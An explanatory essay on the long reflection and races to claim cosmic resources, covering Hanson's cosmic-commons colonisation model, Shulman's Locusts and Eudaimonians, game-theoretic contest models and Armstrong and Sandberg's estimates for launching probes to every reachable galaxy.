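# Races to claim cosmic and terrestrial resources before humanity settles its values

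## Why the order of settling space and settling values matters

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, already safe from catastrophe, works out what it values before it takes irreversible steps such as settling the stars. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, gave the idea its present form. The plan works only if everyone keeps to that order. Space contains an enormous amount of matter and energy that nobody yet uses, and a government, company or small group that started taking it early might leave the rest of humanity with little to decide. How likely that is depends on physics, on how rivals would behave in a race, and on law, since states have already had to settle who may take an unclaimed continent or part of the ocean floor.

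### Safety, then reflection, then action

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) proposes a three-phase plan for humanity, quoted in the essay *What is existential security*: reach existential security, carry out the long reflection, then achieve humanity's potential. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a dystopia with no way out. Existential security means that this risk is low and stays low.

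Keeping existential risk low is harder than lowering it in the first place. At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would last only another hundred centuries on average. If the risk instead started at 1% and shrank by a tenth every century, the chance of surviving every century to come would be about 90%, the limit of the product (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.009)(1 − 0.0081)…. *The Precipice* puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years much higher than 1%, at one in six. Ord wants safety first because, as he told Andy Fitch in an interview about the book, people have mostly learned by trial and error, and after an existential catastrophe they would have no chance to apply the lesson.

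*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects passages from two 2018 interviews in which MacAskill described the reflection. In his account, it begins once extinction risk has fallen almost to zero and people have far better technology and a far better understanding of the world. They then spend perhaps ten thousand years, perhaps a million, on the question of what is worth doing, without moving to the stars or building civilisation in any one way. MacAskill compares this to thinking before choosing a career, with ten thousand years in a future of billions amounting to a few minutes' thought. He thinks that during the reflection humanity should stick to things that look good on nearly any moral view, such as learning more about the world, cooperating and getting better at empathy. He would not even let an obedient and very capable AI system work out what is right and then act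 on it, since that would also close off options.

The case for waiting starts from the fact that people have been confidently wrong about morality before. MacAskill points out that Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. It would be odd if the present generation were the first without a comparable blind spot. *For A Deep Reflection*, which defends waiting, argues that settlers who left a few centuries ago might have taken slavery across the galaxy, and that settlers who left today might take factory farming.

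Much finer disagreements also matter at this scale. The essay contrasts two theories in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares futures with different numbers of people in them. Under totalism, a future's value is the sum of everyone's welfare. Under a critical-level view, each life adds only the amount by which its welfare exceeds some threshold, and a life below the threshold subtracts its shortfall. If the threshold is 5 and a trillion minds each have a welfare of 1, that future is worth plus one trillion under totalism and minus four trillion under the critical-level view. Filling galaxies with such minds would be excellent on the first theory and terrible on the second, and a civilisation might work out which theory to believe only after it had done so.

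The proposal for a long reflection has firm critics, among them the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*. Its supporters also face the problem that it may never happen. MacAskill calls this danger value lock-in, an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, persist for an extremely long time. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review of his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he worries that early settlement of space could be such an event, because the first settlers' norms and laws could determine who may use other celestial bodies. Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA excerpts, sees a similar danger. He argues that if careful and modest altruists end up in control after long thought, humanity has already avoided most of the bad futures. He expects most suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of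 no return before such people have any say.

### The reachable universe and the probes that might settle it

The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so a probe launched now could never reach sufficiently distant galaxies, even at the speed of light. The galaxies it could reach make up the reachable universe, which Ord (2021) calls the affectable universe in *The Edges of Our Universe*. Light that set out at the Big Bang and travelled forever would cover 62.9 billion light years, measured in present-day distances. It has covered 46.4 billion so far, which leaves 16.5 billion as the limit for anything that departs today. A sphere of that radius around Earth contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those now observable.

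Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places it at a redshift of about 1.8, which agrees with Ord's value. Redshift measures how much cosmic expansion has stretched a galaxy's light. The encyclopedia adds that long-exposure pictures like the Hubble Deep Field mostly show galaxies that are now beyond the boundary. The boundary exists only if the expansion keeps accelerating. The standard cosmological model implies that it will, though Ord mentions some evidence against the model.

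Real craft would travel more slowly than light. A craft that averages a fraction *f* of light speed can go *f* times as far as light, and so reach about *f*³ as many galaxies. At half the speed of light that is an eighth of the total, or 2.5 billion galaxies, and at a tenth it is a thousandth, or 20 million. The boundary also moves inwards with time, though Ord puts the relative loss at only about one part in five billion a year.

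Nobody would have to build a separate ship for each of those galaxies, because a self-replicating probe could build copies of itself, and other industry, from material at its destination. *Space governance*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares such a probe to an acorn, which turns earth and sunlight into an oak that produces more acorns. After thirty-five doublings, one probe would become 34 billion, more than the number of reachable galaxies. Biological humans would probably stay at home, but the probes might carry digital minds or the means to recreate human minds.

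The technology to send a probe to another group of galaxies does not exist. A probe would have to survive millions of years in empty space, slow down on arrival and set up a working outpost, and Ord acknowledges that the engineering would not be easy. Still, 80,000 Hours knows of no insurmountable obstacle in the laws of physics, cost or the time available.

### What a rule of first arrival rewards

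A commons is a resource that anyone may use because no owner can exclude them, such as a fishing ground on the high seas. Each boat keeps its whole catch, but a thinner stock hurts every boat, so each crew has a reason to fish sooner and take more than all the crews would choose together. Hanson calls the unowned resources of space, which are open to whoever arrives first, the cosmic commons.

On 22 April 1889 the United States government opened nearly two million acres in what is now Oklahoma to whoever claimed them first. About 50,000 people waited at the boundary for the noon start. A standard homestead was 160 acres, so the land had room for about 12,000 claims, roughly one for every four people waiting. Many settlers would presumably have liked a week to look around if everyone else had waited too, but anyone who stopped alone to test the soil or look for water risked losing the plot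 to someone else. The rule rewarded speed and also encouraged cheating. Some people, the "sooners", slipped in before noon even though the official proclamation denied early entrants any right to claim.

That penalty was enforceable because a government could cancel a claim. The same government had earlier assigned this territory to the Creek and Seminole peoples, then got it back from them after the Civil War. On Earth, a stronger party can take away what someone holds, justly or not.

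Settlement of distant galaxies may be hard to reverse. An order to turn back travels at the speed of light, so if it leaves one year after a probe that moves at 99% of that speed, it needs 99 years to catch up, and the probe may carry instructions to ignore it. Once the probe has copied itself, the order has to reach every copy. Ord calculates that a craft can travel at most half the radius of the reachable universe and still return. Seven-eighths of the reachable universe, by volume, is farther away than that, and not even a signal sent from there could reach home. 80,000 Hours also quotes the writer Holden Karnofsky, who thinks that whoever runs the expansion might choose the settlements' rulers and values in a way that stays stable for many billions of years.

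### The argument in four premises

Foreclosure is the removal, by one party's act, of choices that others would have had after reflection. The worry that early settlement would amount to foreclosure rests on four premises:

1. Someone can launch before the reflection ends.
2. The first party to launch gets there first.
3. Nobody can take a holding back from the party that has it.
4. The launcher's values then govern how that party uses its holdings.

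If all four are true, whoever launches first decides for everyone, and anyone who foresees this has a reason to launch early, even if they would rather wait. A government that favours reflection but distrusts its rivals is in the same position as the settler who would like to test the soil.

None of the premises is obviously true. The first needs only one defector, and leaving the planet is becoming cheaper. 80,000 Hours reports that the cost of lifting a kilogram into space has fallen from roughly $50,000 to less than $1,500 in four decades. But reaching orbit is far easier than reaching another galaxy. The second premise could fail because a faster craft, built later, might overtake a slower one. The third depends on whether holding a place takes far fewer resources than taking it, and 80,000 Hours allows that attackers might have the advantage in space instead. On the fourth, Ord raises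 the possibility that a civilisation's values drift over such long periods into something very different. Later sections test each premise, first with models of races between the stars and within the Solar System, then against the rules that states have made for Africa, Antarctica, the deep seabed and outer space.

The first premise used to make the whole argument look remote, because interstellar launches seemed centuries away. People who expect AI to speed up technology think launches could come sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and it lists races to grab resources beyond Earth among the hard-to-reverse challenges that would follow. It estimates that human research effort grows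 by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort, if the trends of early 2025 continued, would multiply at least 25-fold a year once it matched the human total. Forethought's researchers accept that progress would be less explosive in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, which probably include much of spacecraft engineering. They worry that human decisions would not speed up to match, which they liken to living through the past century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI could also shorten the reflection. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that a few years of AI-assisted thought might achieve more than a thousand years of unaided human thought. It is much easier to imagine rivals agreeing to pause for a few years than for ten thousand, but they would have to agree during the same few years in which the first launches became possible.

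## Hanson's model of colonists who burn the cosmic commons

If rivals failed to agree on a pause and some of them launched, their descendants would keep competing for empty stars long after they left. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) tried to work out how that competition would shape the competitors. He was asking about advanced alien civilisations, whose behaviour astronomers at the time mostly predicted from intuition. Some assumed that life fills every niche it can reach, while Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that only peaceful civilisations would last long enough to colonise much of the galaxy. Hanson thought selection might determine how colonists behaved, whatever the first ones were like, and his argument applies just as well to settlers from Earth.

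### Seeds and oases

In the model, space is nearly empty, with scattered oases such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and launches more seeds, which do the same elsewhere if they survive the flight. A self-replicating probe is one kind of seed. Some seeds fail on the way because they break down or hit dust or cosmic rays.

The model's results depend mainly on three assumptions. First, nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first seed to land in one keeps it. Hanson finds it hard to see how anyone could enforce such rights against seeds moving at a good fraction of the speed of light. Second, colonists differ in their values, or their values can change, and each colony is free to act on its own. Third, before the expansion meets a wave of colonists from somewhere else, it runs long enough for selection to determine who is at the front. Hanson also keeps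 technology fixed, on the grounds that engineers eventually run out of better designs, and at first he treats all oases as alike.

These assumptions are strong, and Hanson doesn't claim they are the only reasonable ones. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 chapter about life a million years from now, he gave a similar set of assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants.

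### The growth condition and the frontier rule

The model turns on how many living seeds one colony can deliver to the next region of space:

G = R(T − x/v) / (C(v,h) · A(bx))

The symbols mean the following:

- *x* is the distance a seed flies, *v* its speed and *h* its hardness, meaning how well it withstands the hazards of the trip.
- *T* is the time from one landing to the next. The flight takes *x/v*, so *T − x/v* is how long the colony stays at its oasis before it launches, including the time the seed needs to stop there.
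- *R* is what the colony has gathered during that stay, after it has paid for its launching equipment.
- *C* is the cost of each seed, which depends on its speed and hardness.
- *b* sets how quickly the trip destroys seeds. It also depends on speed and hardness.
- *A* is the number of seeds a colony must launch over that distance to expect one survivor.

So R/C is the number of seeds launched, and dividing by A gives the expected number of survivors, G.

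A lineage of colonists moves outward at an average speed of x/T. Empty oases are plentiful at the front, so a lineage can keep going as long as each colony at least replaces itself (G ≥ 1). The frontier rule is therefore to choose the distance, timing, speed and hardness that maximise x/T under that constraint.

At the maximum, G equals exactly 1. If each colony at the front could deliver two living seeds, some colonists could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, deliver slightly fewer than two, and still grow in number while pulling ahead. Their descendants would become the new front, and the process would repeat until each colony only replaced itself. On average, one seed from each oasis survives, whether the colony launched ten or ten trillion. Similarly, a wild plant may scatter thousands of seeds, of which on average one grows up to scatter its own.

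Hanson gives no figures for real spacecraft, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of those still flying fail in each light year. A colony can launch no seeds for its first twenty years and one seed at year 20. The number it can launch then grows tenfold every decade until year 60, when the easy resources run out.

| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives (light years) | Years per generation | Speed of the lineage (fraction of light speed) |
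|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 3.3 | 37 | 0.091 |
| 40 | 100 | 6.6 | 53 | 0.125 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 70 | 0.143 |
| 60 | 10,000 | 13.3 | 87 | 0.153 |
| 70 | 20,000 | 14.3 | 99 | 0.145 |
| 80 | 30,000 | 14.9 | 110 | 0.136 |

The winners launch at year 60 and lose 9,999 seeds out of 10,000. A more careful lineage could send the same number only 6.6 light years, and in each generation a hundred would survive instead of one. But it would advance at 0.091 of light speed and fall steadily behind.

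Because so many seeds die, colonies gain a lot by making them tougher. If a seed is twice as hard, so that hazards destroy it half as fast per light year, the number a colony must launch falls to its square root. The colony in the example could launch 100 of these seeds instead of 10,000, and would be willing to spend up to a hundred times as many resources on each. Hanson gives a larger example, in which a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are four times as penetrating.

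### Why the front ends up valuing speed

The frontier rule applies whatever the colonists care about. In the example, a lineage that devotes a tenth of its resources to music, science or making its members happy launches 9,000 seeds where its neighbours launch 10,000. It has to aim about 0.15 light years closer each time, which slows it by 0.8%. When the front has advanced 10,000 light years, this lineage is 80 light years behind and all the oases ahead of it have owners, even though nobody attacked it or changed its mind.

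Eventually, the only colonists left at the front are those who value whatever keeps them there. They might value speed for its own sake, or tell themselves another story that leads to the same behavior. Hanson expects them to spend very little on luxuries and to ignore what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left. He thinks they could still find nobility and happiness in a life they regard as normal.

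Colonists who fall behind also keep racing, at least if competition has been intense. Luck can put a colonist behind or bring one back to the front, so selection favours those who keep trying to catch up. In Hanson's second equation, which models these colonists, the value of landing somewhere equals the number of seeds a colony there could deliver to its next target, times the chance that a seed finds an empty oasis at that target, times the value of landing there. Colonists choose the flight plan that maximises this product. As crowding worsens, later generations stay longer at each oasis and care slightly less about being near the front, though they still try to catch up.

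Hanson's model contradicts the fourth premise of the argument for foreclosure, that the launcher's values go on to govern its holdings. In the model, the colonization front looks the same after enough generations whether the founders were monks or tyrants. For anyone who wants humanity to reflect first, this is arguably worse than ordinary lock-in, because no launcher chose the values that prevail.

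### Late departures and unused stars

The title suggests a stampede that leaves nothing behind, but two of the paper's results point the other way.

In Hanson's model, frontier colonists leave late. In the table, a colony that launches at year 30 loses to one that waits until year 60. Each extra decade of tenfold growth adds 3.3 light years to the distance a colony can cover, which more than makes up for the delay, so the colony should leave only when growth slows. Hanson proves this for the leading edge when seeds face a constant risk per unit of distance, and for any wave that has settled into a steady shape. If the first settlers from Earth followed similar strategies, they would not leave the Solar System in earnest until economic growth here began to slow. So far, growth rates have tended to rise.

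So a party that cared only about winning would still have a reason to stay at home for a while, though it is unclear how long. Hanson suggests, from the pattern of earlier economic transitions, that within this century the economy might double every two weeks. At that rate it would grow about 67 million times larger in a year. Such growth could not last long, so the slowdown might come only a few years after the speed-up. The model also assumes that technology is fixed, which is unrealistic for the period just before a first launch. Hanson lists technological change among the things that a study of how colonization begins would have to add.

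According to the same chapter, an agreement would have to come between the time competitive launches first become possible and the time the colonists are out of reach. While the home economy is still growing or innovating quickly, anyone who leaves early risks being overrun by richer and better-equipped pursuers. That threat weakens as growth slows, and once enough colonists with different aims are far enough away and moving fast enough, nobody behind them can reward or punish what they do. Hanson also describes an extreme alternative in which a strong central government keeps every colonist to one standard personality for a million years. Colonisation could then be as slow as everyone wanted, because each colonist would stop the others from changing.

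The second result is that the colonists leave many resources behind, because they want those that yield returns quickly. Collecting most of a star's light or extracting much of its mass might take so long that the front would be far away before they finished. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that turns the kindling into ash while "leaving slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". Because each oasis has limited resources and some losses in flight are unavoidable, colonists will accept only a certain minimum growth rate or higher, and will settle only up to a maximum share of oases.

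In Hanson's model, an alien colonisation wave could have passed nearby stars and left them shining. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that local matter intercepted less than 1% of the light from each, which would mean that no wave had passed if waves always used everything. To test whether one had passed, he suggested looking for a wall of activity at some great distance, an unexplained local shortage of the resources that support fast growth, and perhaps some abandoned mines.

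The leftovers are mildly good news for the long reflection, because a patient civilisation that set out later might find most of the starlight still available if most resources are slow to exploit. Hanson acknowledges that such slower waves are possible and calls his neglect of them perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. A second wave from the same origin that moved at 79% of the first one's speed would cover about half the volume. But the model does not allow a patient civilisation to go first, and it does not estimate how much of the total value is in the resources that the first wave burns.

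### Locusts and Eudaimonians

In 2012 Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher, asked how badly a civilisation with good aims would do in such a race. He imagined two civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could behave like Locusts until they reached the most distant galaxies and only then start creating happy lives.

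The instruction to change course later slows Eudaimonians down. But a probe that can build industry at its destination must already carry huge amounts of software and data, so the extra directives might add one part in a billion to its memory. Fuel, shielding and machinery weigh far more than memory, and Shulman guessed that the loss of speed might be one part in a trillion. At that rate, Eudaimonians would fall one hundredth of a light year behind Locusts over 10 billion light years. Bad luck with dust and the distances between stars would matter more.

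Even that would eventually ruin them in an endless universe, but the reachable universe has an edge, so selection can act over only several billion light years. Shulman also doubted that the values would drift. Living things make errors when they copy their genes, but a probe can correct its errors by comparing redundant copies of its instructions. If he is right, the selection Hanson describes has much less variation to act on, and the founders' values govern what they hold, whether those values are good or bad.

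Shulman's argument depends on the Eudaimonians planning well. One reader accepted his main point but said that competing as hard as everyone else and stopping at the right time takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a person who has it. Another reader wondered who would pay to put happy lives in the payload when a plain replicator is cheaper. Shulman thought plain replicators would have trouble finding sponsors, since nobody gets excited about Locusts and launching takes a huge effort.

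Shulman suggested that a civilisation could instruct its probes to obey later orders sent out behind the colonisation front, without first specifying what the good life is. It could then claim places first and decide what to do with them afterwards. It would lose very little by thinking for a while, because the reachable universe shrinks so slowly. But it would still have taken those places from everybody else. Shulman acknowledged that even if two competing civilisations wasted nothing, a Eudaimonian who gets half the universe may do half as much good as one who gets all of it.

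### What Wei Dai and Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about

The Eudaimonians' plan is an example of a more general idea from work on AI. *The strategy-stealing assumption* describes an AI system with good aims that copies the strategy of one with bad aims, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead". If copying always works, those with good values keep their initial share of influence. Wei Dai, a cryptographer whom Hanson had thanked for comments on the 1998 paper, objected in an online discussion that copying protects a party only when one side's gain is the other side's loss. If both sides burn resources in a race for space, a party that copies its rival keeps its share of a smaller total.

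Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that he doubted much would be burned. He guessed that a tiny fraction of a civilisation's resources would be enough to launch an absurd number of probes at close to maximum speed, so using more would not help. He said he had not looked into it seriously. Wei Dai answered by quoting a language model's explanation, which matched his own understanding, that the energy a probe needs rises without limit as it approaches the speed of light, so racers would have to turn nearly everything nearby into propulsion.

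Near light speed, small gains in speed take a lot of energy, but it doesn't follow that a race would use up much of the available resources. A probe's kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where m is its mass, v is its speed, c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Going from 90% to 99% of light speed takes 4.7 times the energy and shortens any trip by 9%. Going on to 99.9% takes another 3.5 times the energy and saves less than 1%. On a trip of a billion light years, that last gain is still a lead of nine million years, which would easily win a galaxy if the first to arrive gets it, so racers might spend the energy. Whether this takes a large share of their resources depends on how much a fast probe needs compared with what a star can supply. Anders Sandberg studied two groups racing from one star and found that speed needs few resources.

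Wei Dai's second argument, which does not rely on speed, was that a racer could send more ships, including warships and escorts. Nobody in the discussion had an estimate for this. One participant who had spent time on the question had lowered his credence that uncoordinated settlement of the galaxy would waste most of its resources to about 30%. He pointed out that Hanson never calculates the fraction lost in his papers. Colonists who burned most of the starlight emitted during the race would be burning "the commons" in Hanson's sense, but that starlight might be less than a millionth of what the galaxy holds. He did not rule out heavy waste, and thought people were quite ignorant about it either way.

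### The contest model

Wei Dai put his intuition into a small model. Two players each own half of Galaxy 1 and compete for Galaxy 2, which is the same size. Player A spends *a* of its holdings on the competition and player B spends *b*, and each gets a share of Galaxy 2 in proportion to its spending. A ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

where the first term is what it has left and the second is what it wins. To find A's best choice, differentiate with respect to *a* and set the result to zero:

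−1 + b/(a + b)² = 0

B has the same problem, so the two spend equally. Setting b = a gives 1/(4a) = 1, so a = 0.25. Each player spends half of what it had and they split Galaxy 2 evenly, so each ends with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had split Galaxy 2 evenly without spending anything, each would have a whole galaxy. That outcome is not stable on its own, because if one player spends nothing, the other can win all of Galaxy 2 with a tiny effort.

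Together, the players have burned half of Galaxy 1, a quarter of all the resources in the model. Wei Dai considered only two equal galaxies. The rest of this passage extends his model with calculations that are not his.

Let the prize be V times the players' combined starting resources. Each player now wants to spend V/4, and does so if it has that much, so the share of all resources lost is V/2 divided by 1 + V. Once V passes 2, the players want to spend more than they own, so they spend everything, and the share lost is 1/(1 + V).

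| Size of the prize, V | Spent by each player (of its 0.5) | Share of all resources lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1% |

The loss peaks at one third of the total. A larger prize makes the players more desperate, but they can only burn what they already have, which is then a small part of the total. More players raise the peak, but it stays just under one half even with a very large number of them, so the players cannot burn most of the total in a single round.

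The model also assumes that doubling one's spending doubles one's odds, which Greenblatt would dispute. In a more general version, doubling one's spending multiplies one's odds by 2^r, and Wei Dai's case is r = 1. For smaller values of r, and a prize equal to the starting holdings, each player spends r/4. The two lose 2.5% of all resources at r = 0.1 and 0.25% at r = 0.01. If reaching nearly maximal speed takes few resources and extra ships add little, r is small and the commons survive, but r is not small if the extra ships win battles.

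### When the contest repeats

Hanson's colonists do not race once. Each oasis they win pays for the next attempt, and so the single-round ceiling no longer protects them.

Suppose the two players in Wei Dai's model go on to compete for a third galaxy of the same size, then a fourth, and so on. They burn half a galaxy in every round. After ten rounds they have burned five of eleven galaxies, or 45%, and the share approaches 50% as the rounds continue. Ten players with equal holdings would burn nine tenths of a galaxy every round, which comes to 82% of the total after ten rounds and approaches 90%. With ten players, most of the commons burns even though every player wants to keep resources and none is a Locust.

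If one player is a Locust that spends everything it owns in every round, and the other makes its best reply considering only the current galaxy, the Locust takes 71% of the second galaxy, 84% of the third and 92% of the fourth. This is a small example of the selection Hanson describes, in which new territory goes to whoever holds back least. The other player still ends up with about 0.62 of a galaxy, which is more than the 0.5 it would have had if it had matched the Locust's spending every time, because both would then have burned each galaxy to win the next. When the prize is ten times as large as everything the players hold, matching the Locust is clearly worthwhile and little is wasted. The Eudaimonian strategy of copying Locusts therefore works best if the early prizes are enormous.

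The prizes might be very large compared with what the contestants already hold. The first prize for a civilisation with one star is a galaxy of many billions of stars. If probes can go directly from that galaxy to every other reachable one, the race has one or two rounds, each with a vast prize, and the contestants burn almost nothing by comparison. If probes have to stop often, each new prize soon becomes small relative to existing holdings. A front that advances in equal steps adds seven times the volume it already holds in its first step, a little over twice in its second, and only about a third in its tenth. After the first few steps, the players are back in the range where two of them burn half of each new prize.

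The number of stops matters about as much as the resources needed to travel faster. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly travel a million light years in a single voyage, so colonists must make many stops and selection acts over many generations. The participant with the 30% estimate thought a civilisation could probably reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops, and so doubted that the colonists would turn into Locusts, though he worried more about settlement between galaxies. Wei Dai suggested that direct flights might become uncompetitive beyond some range, perhaps ten times the typical distance between neighbouring galaxies, and that colonies might be able to harvest stars quickly by feeding them to small black holes. Colonies in the middle would then always have tempting targets and plenty of fuel to spend on reaching them, but nobody has shown which view is right.

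Both players would do better by agreeing to divide the prize, and Greenblatt expected such negotiations to be fairly easy, partly because he thought strongly Locust-like values were unlikely. Wei Dai doubted that the more cautious side would do well in them. He described a game in which player A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and mutual ruin at 0, while B values its own victory at 3 and anything else at 0. Each in turn can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

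B moves second and will press, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than the 1.5 it would expect from passing. A anticipates this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing first is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Nobody presses the button and nothing burns, but B gets everything because only A minds losing the world.

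## Two groups racing from the same star

How much a race for the stars would use up depends on the resources needed to send a fast probe. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out some figures in *Eternity in six hours*, where they asked whether a civilisation could launch probes straight at every galaxy it could ever reach. They were studying the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has seen any sign of aliens although the universe has so many places for them to come from. If crossing between galaxies is easy, aliens could have come here from millions of other galaxies as well as this one, and their absence is even stranger. To show that it is easy, Armstrong and Sandberg described how humans might do it.

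### Launching at every galaxy at once

The plan assumes that people will eventually be able to do on purpose anything that happens in nature, and to automate any task they can do. If so, the project's size is much less of an obstacle, because machines can build more machines. The payload can also be tiny. The acorn in 80,000 Hours' comparison weighs about a gram, and Armstrong and Sandberg settled on 30 grams for a device that could land on an asteroid and start building. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, the payload of a self-replicating probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on much more cautious assumptions.

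The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, many solar collectors that orbit the Sun and capture a substantial share of its output. Automated machines would build it by taking Mercury apart. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface and use a tenth of the power to throw material into space, where other machines take five years to turn half of it into new collectors. Those collectors send power back to Mercury, so the next batch is larger. Mercury is gone after 31 years, and most of it disappears in the last four. When growth is this fast, changing the details of any one step makes little difference to the total time.

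Unlike Hanson's colonists, who hop from star to star, these probes would fly directly to their target galaxies, because once a probe is coasting through empty space, reaching a distant galaxy takes no more fuel than reaching a near one, only more time. A launcher at home can bring the probe up to speed, but the probe has to carry whatever it needs to slow down, and the fuel for that grows steeply with speed. Armstrong and Sandberg considered three kinds of rocket for braking, and also a probe with no braking rocket, which the expansion of the universe would slow on its way to the most distant galaxies.

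| Braking method | Speed (fraction of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 0.5 | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 0.8 | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 0.99 | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| No rocket | 0.99 | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

These times assume that the swarm powers only the launches, that it delivers a third of the Sun's output and that the launchers lose half of what they receive. They allow for two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 99% of light speed, where even a tiny grain of dust can destroy a probe. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies. With the 500-tonne payload, the launches would take about 750 to 11,400 years.

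*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a smaller figure, estimating that less than a minute of the Sun's output would be enough to accelerate ten billion 1 kg probes to 99% of light speed. The two estimates agree once they include the same number of probes and the same energy losses. A 1 kg probe at that speed has a kinetic energy of 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, so ten billion of them take about 14 seconds of the Sun's output without losses. Sending 40 to each of ten billion galaxies raises that to about ten minutes, and losses in the swarm and the launchers raise it to nearly an hour.

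Armstrong and Sandberg thought the weakest parts of their design were its assumptions about rocket efficiency and the dust between galaxies. Dust could destroy probes on the way, so the number required per galaxy grows exponentially with the density of dangerous dust. For the longest trips at 99% of light speed, they calculated 30.7, which they rounded up to 40. With ten times as much dust, the number would be 30.7 to the tenth power, or more than 700 trillion.

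Heavier probes might cope better. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), whose author says he is not a physicist, describes a long needle of about 50 tonnes, most of it shielding. It would travel at 90% of light speed, with 100 to 1,000 aimed at each galaxy. Launching a trillion of them would take about six months of the Sun's energy output, before losses. That is far more than the 2013 estimate, but a civilisation with a Dyson swarm could still supply that energy by spreading the launches over a few thousand years.

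A launch needs so little energy that humanity would not have to unite to carry it out. A group with a thousandth of the swarm could power the six-hour fusion plan in 250 days. Armstrong and Sandberg expected that as the total energy supply grew, groups that wanted to expand would become able to do so alone. A government with no use for other galaxies might then send probes to them anyway, to prevent any such group from escaping its control. They doubted that the selection effect Hanson describes would have much time to act, because at most two or three launches would separate any star from home.

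### How much speed a group can buy

The 2013 plan was designed to be feasible, but nobody had optimised it for speed, as rivals would. Sandberg (2018) addresses that problem in *Space races*. He imagines a civilisation at the end of technological progress that can automate anything found in nature and convert matter completely into energy.

Suppose a group has a total mass *R* to spend. It makes a fraction *f* of this into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, which yields (1 − f)Rc². Probes with a total mass of *fR* have a kinetic energy of (γ − 1)fRc², where γ is again 1/√(1 − v²/c²). If the two are equal, then

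γ = 1/f, and so v = c√(1 − f²)

A group that makes half of its mass into probes can launch them at 87% of light speed, and one that makes only a tenth into probes can reach 99.5%. If a group with total mass *R* launches *N* probes of mass *m*, the fraction it makes into probes, *f*, is *Nm*/*R*. The Lorentz factor γ is therefore *R*/(*Nm*), which is the mass available for each probe divided by the probe's own mass.

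For example, a group that can spend twice a probe's mass on each probe gets γ = 2, and its probes take 1,155 years to cover 1,000 light years. A rival with four times the resources per probe gets γ = 8 and arrives in 1,008 years. A further tenfold increase saves only about 8 years, since light takes 1,000. At high speeds, a probe that travels *L* light years arrives about L/(2γ²) years after a beam of light that left at the same time, so extra resources soon save very little time.

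Real engines would do worse than the example assumes. The example also gives each probe the same mass at any speed, although a faster probe needs more fuel to stop. Even with a perfect rocket whose exhaust is pure light, Sandberg calculates that a probe has to weigh 3.7 times as much as its payload to stop from γ = 2, and 19.9 times as much to stop from γ = 10. By the same formula, delivering a given payload at γ = 8 takes about 17 times the resources needed at γ = 2, and a probe with a fusion rocket would have to weigh about 64,000 times its payload to stop from γ = 2.

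Interstellar gas also limits a probe's speed, because it hits a fast probe like a beam of protons. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12. A thin cylinder one metre long, with a front face of one square centimetre, could reach a γ of 96 before getting that hot.

Sandberg's figures mostly support Greenblatt in his argument with Wei Dai about how much a race would use up. To launch at a γ of 100 million, far beyond what known materials could survive, a group would have to collect matter from a region 464 times as wide as it would need for γ = 2, and so 100 million times the volume. If one solar system is enough for γ = 2, this comes to 100 million solar systems, or about a thousandth of a galaxy with 100 billion stars, while the prize is billions of galaxies.

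### Why the richer group wins unless it is surprised

Suppose two groups start from the same star at the same time. Sandberg assumes that whoever reaches a place first keeps it, because an owner who can convert matter into energy could destroy everything there before an invader took it, and the invader would lose whatever it had used in the attack. He admits that this would not deter an invader who wanted something other than resources.

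On that assumption, the richer group can send a probe of the same mass to every place the poorer group has chosen and put a little more energy into each, so its probes always arrive first. The poorer group could start with 49% of the resources and end up with nothing.

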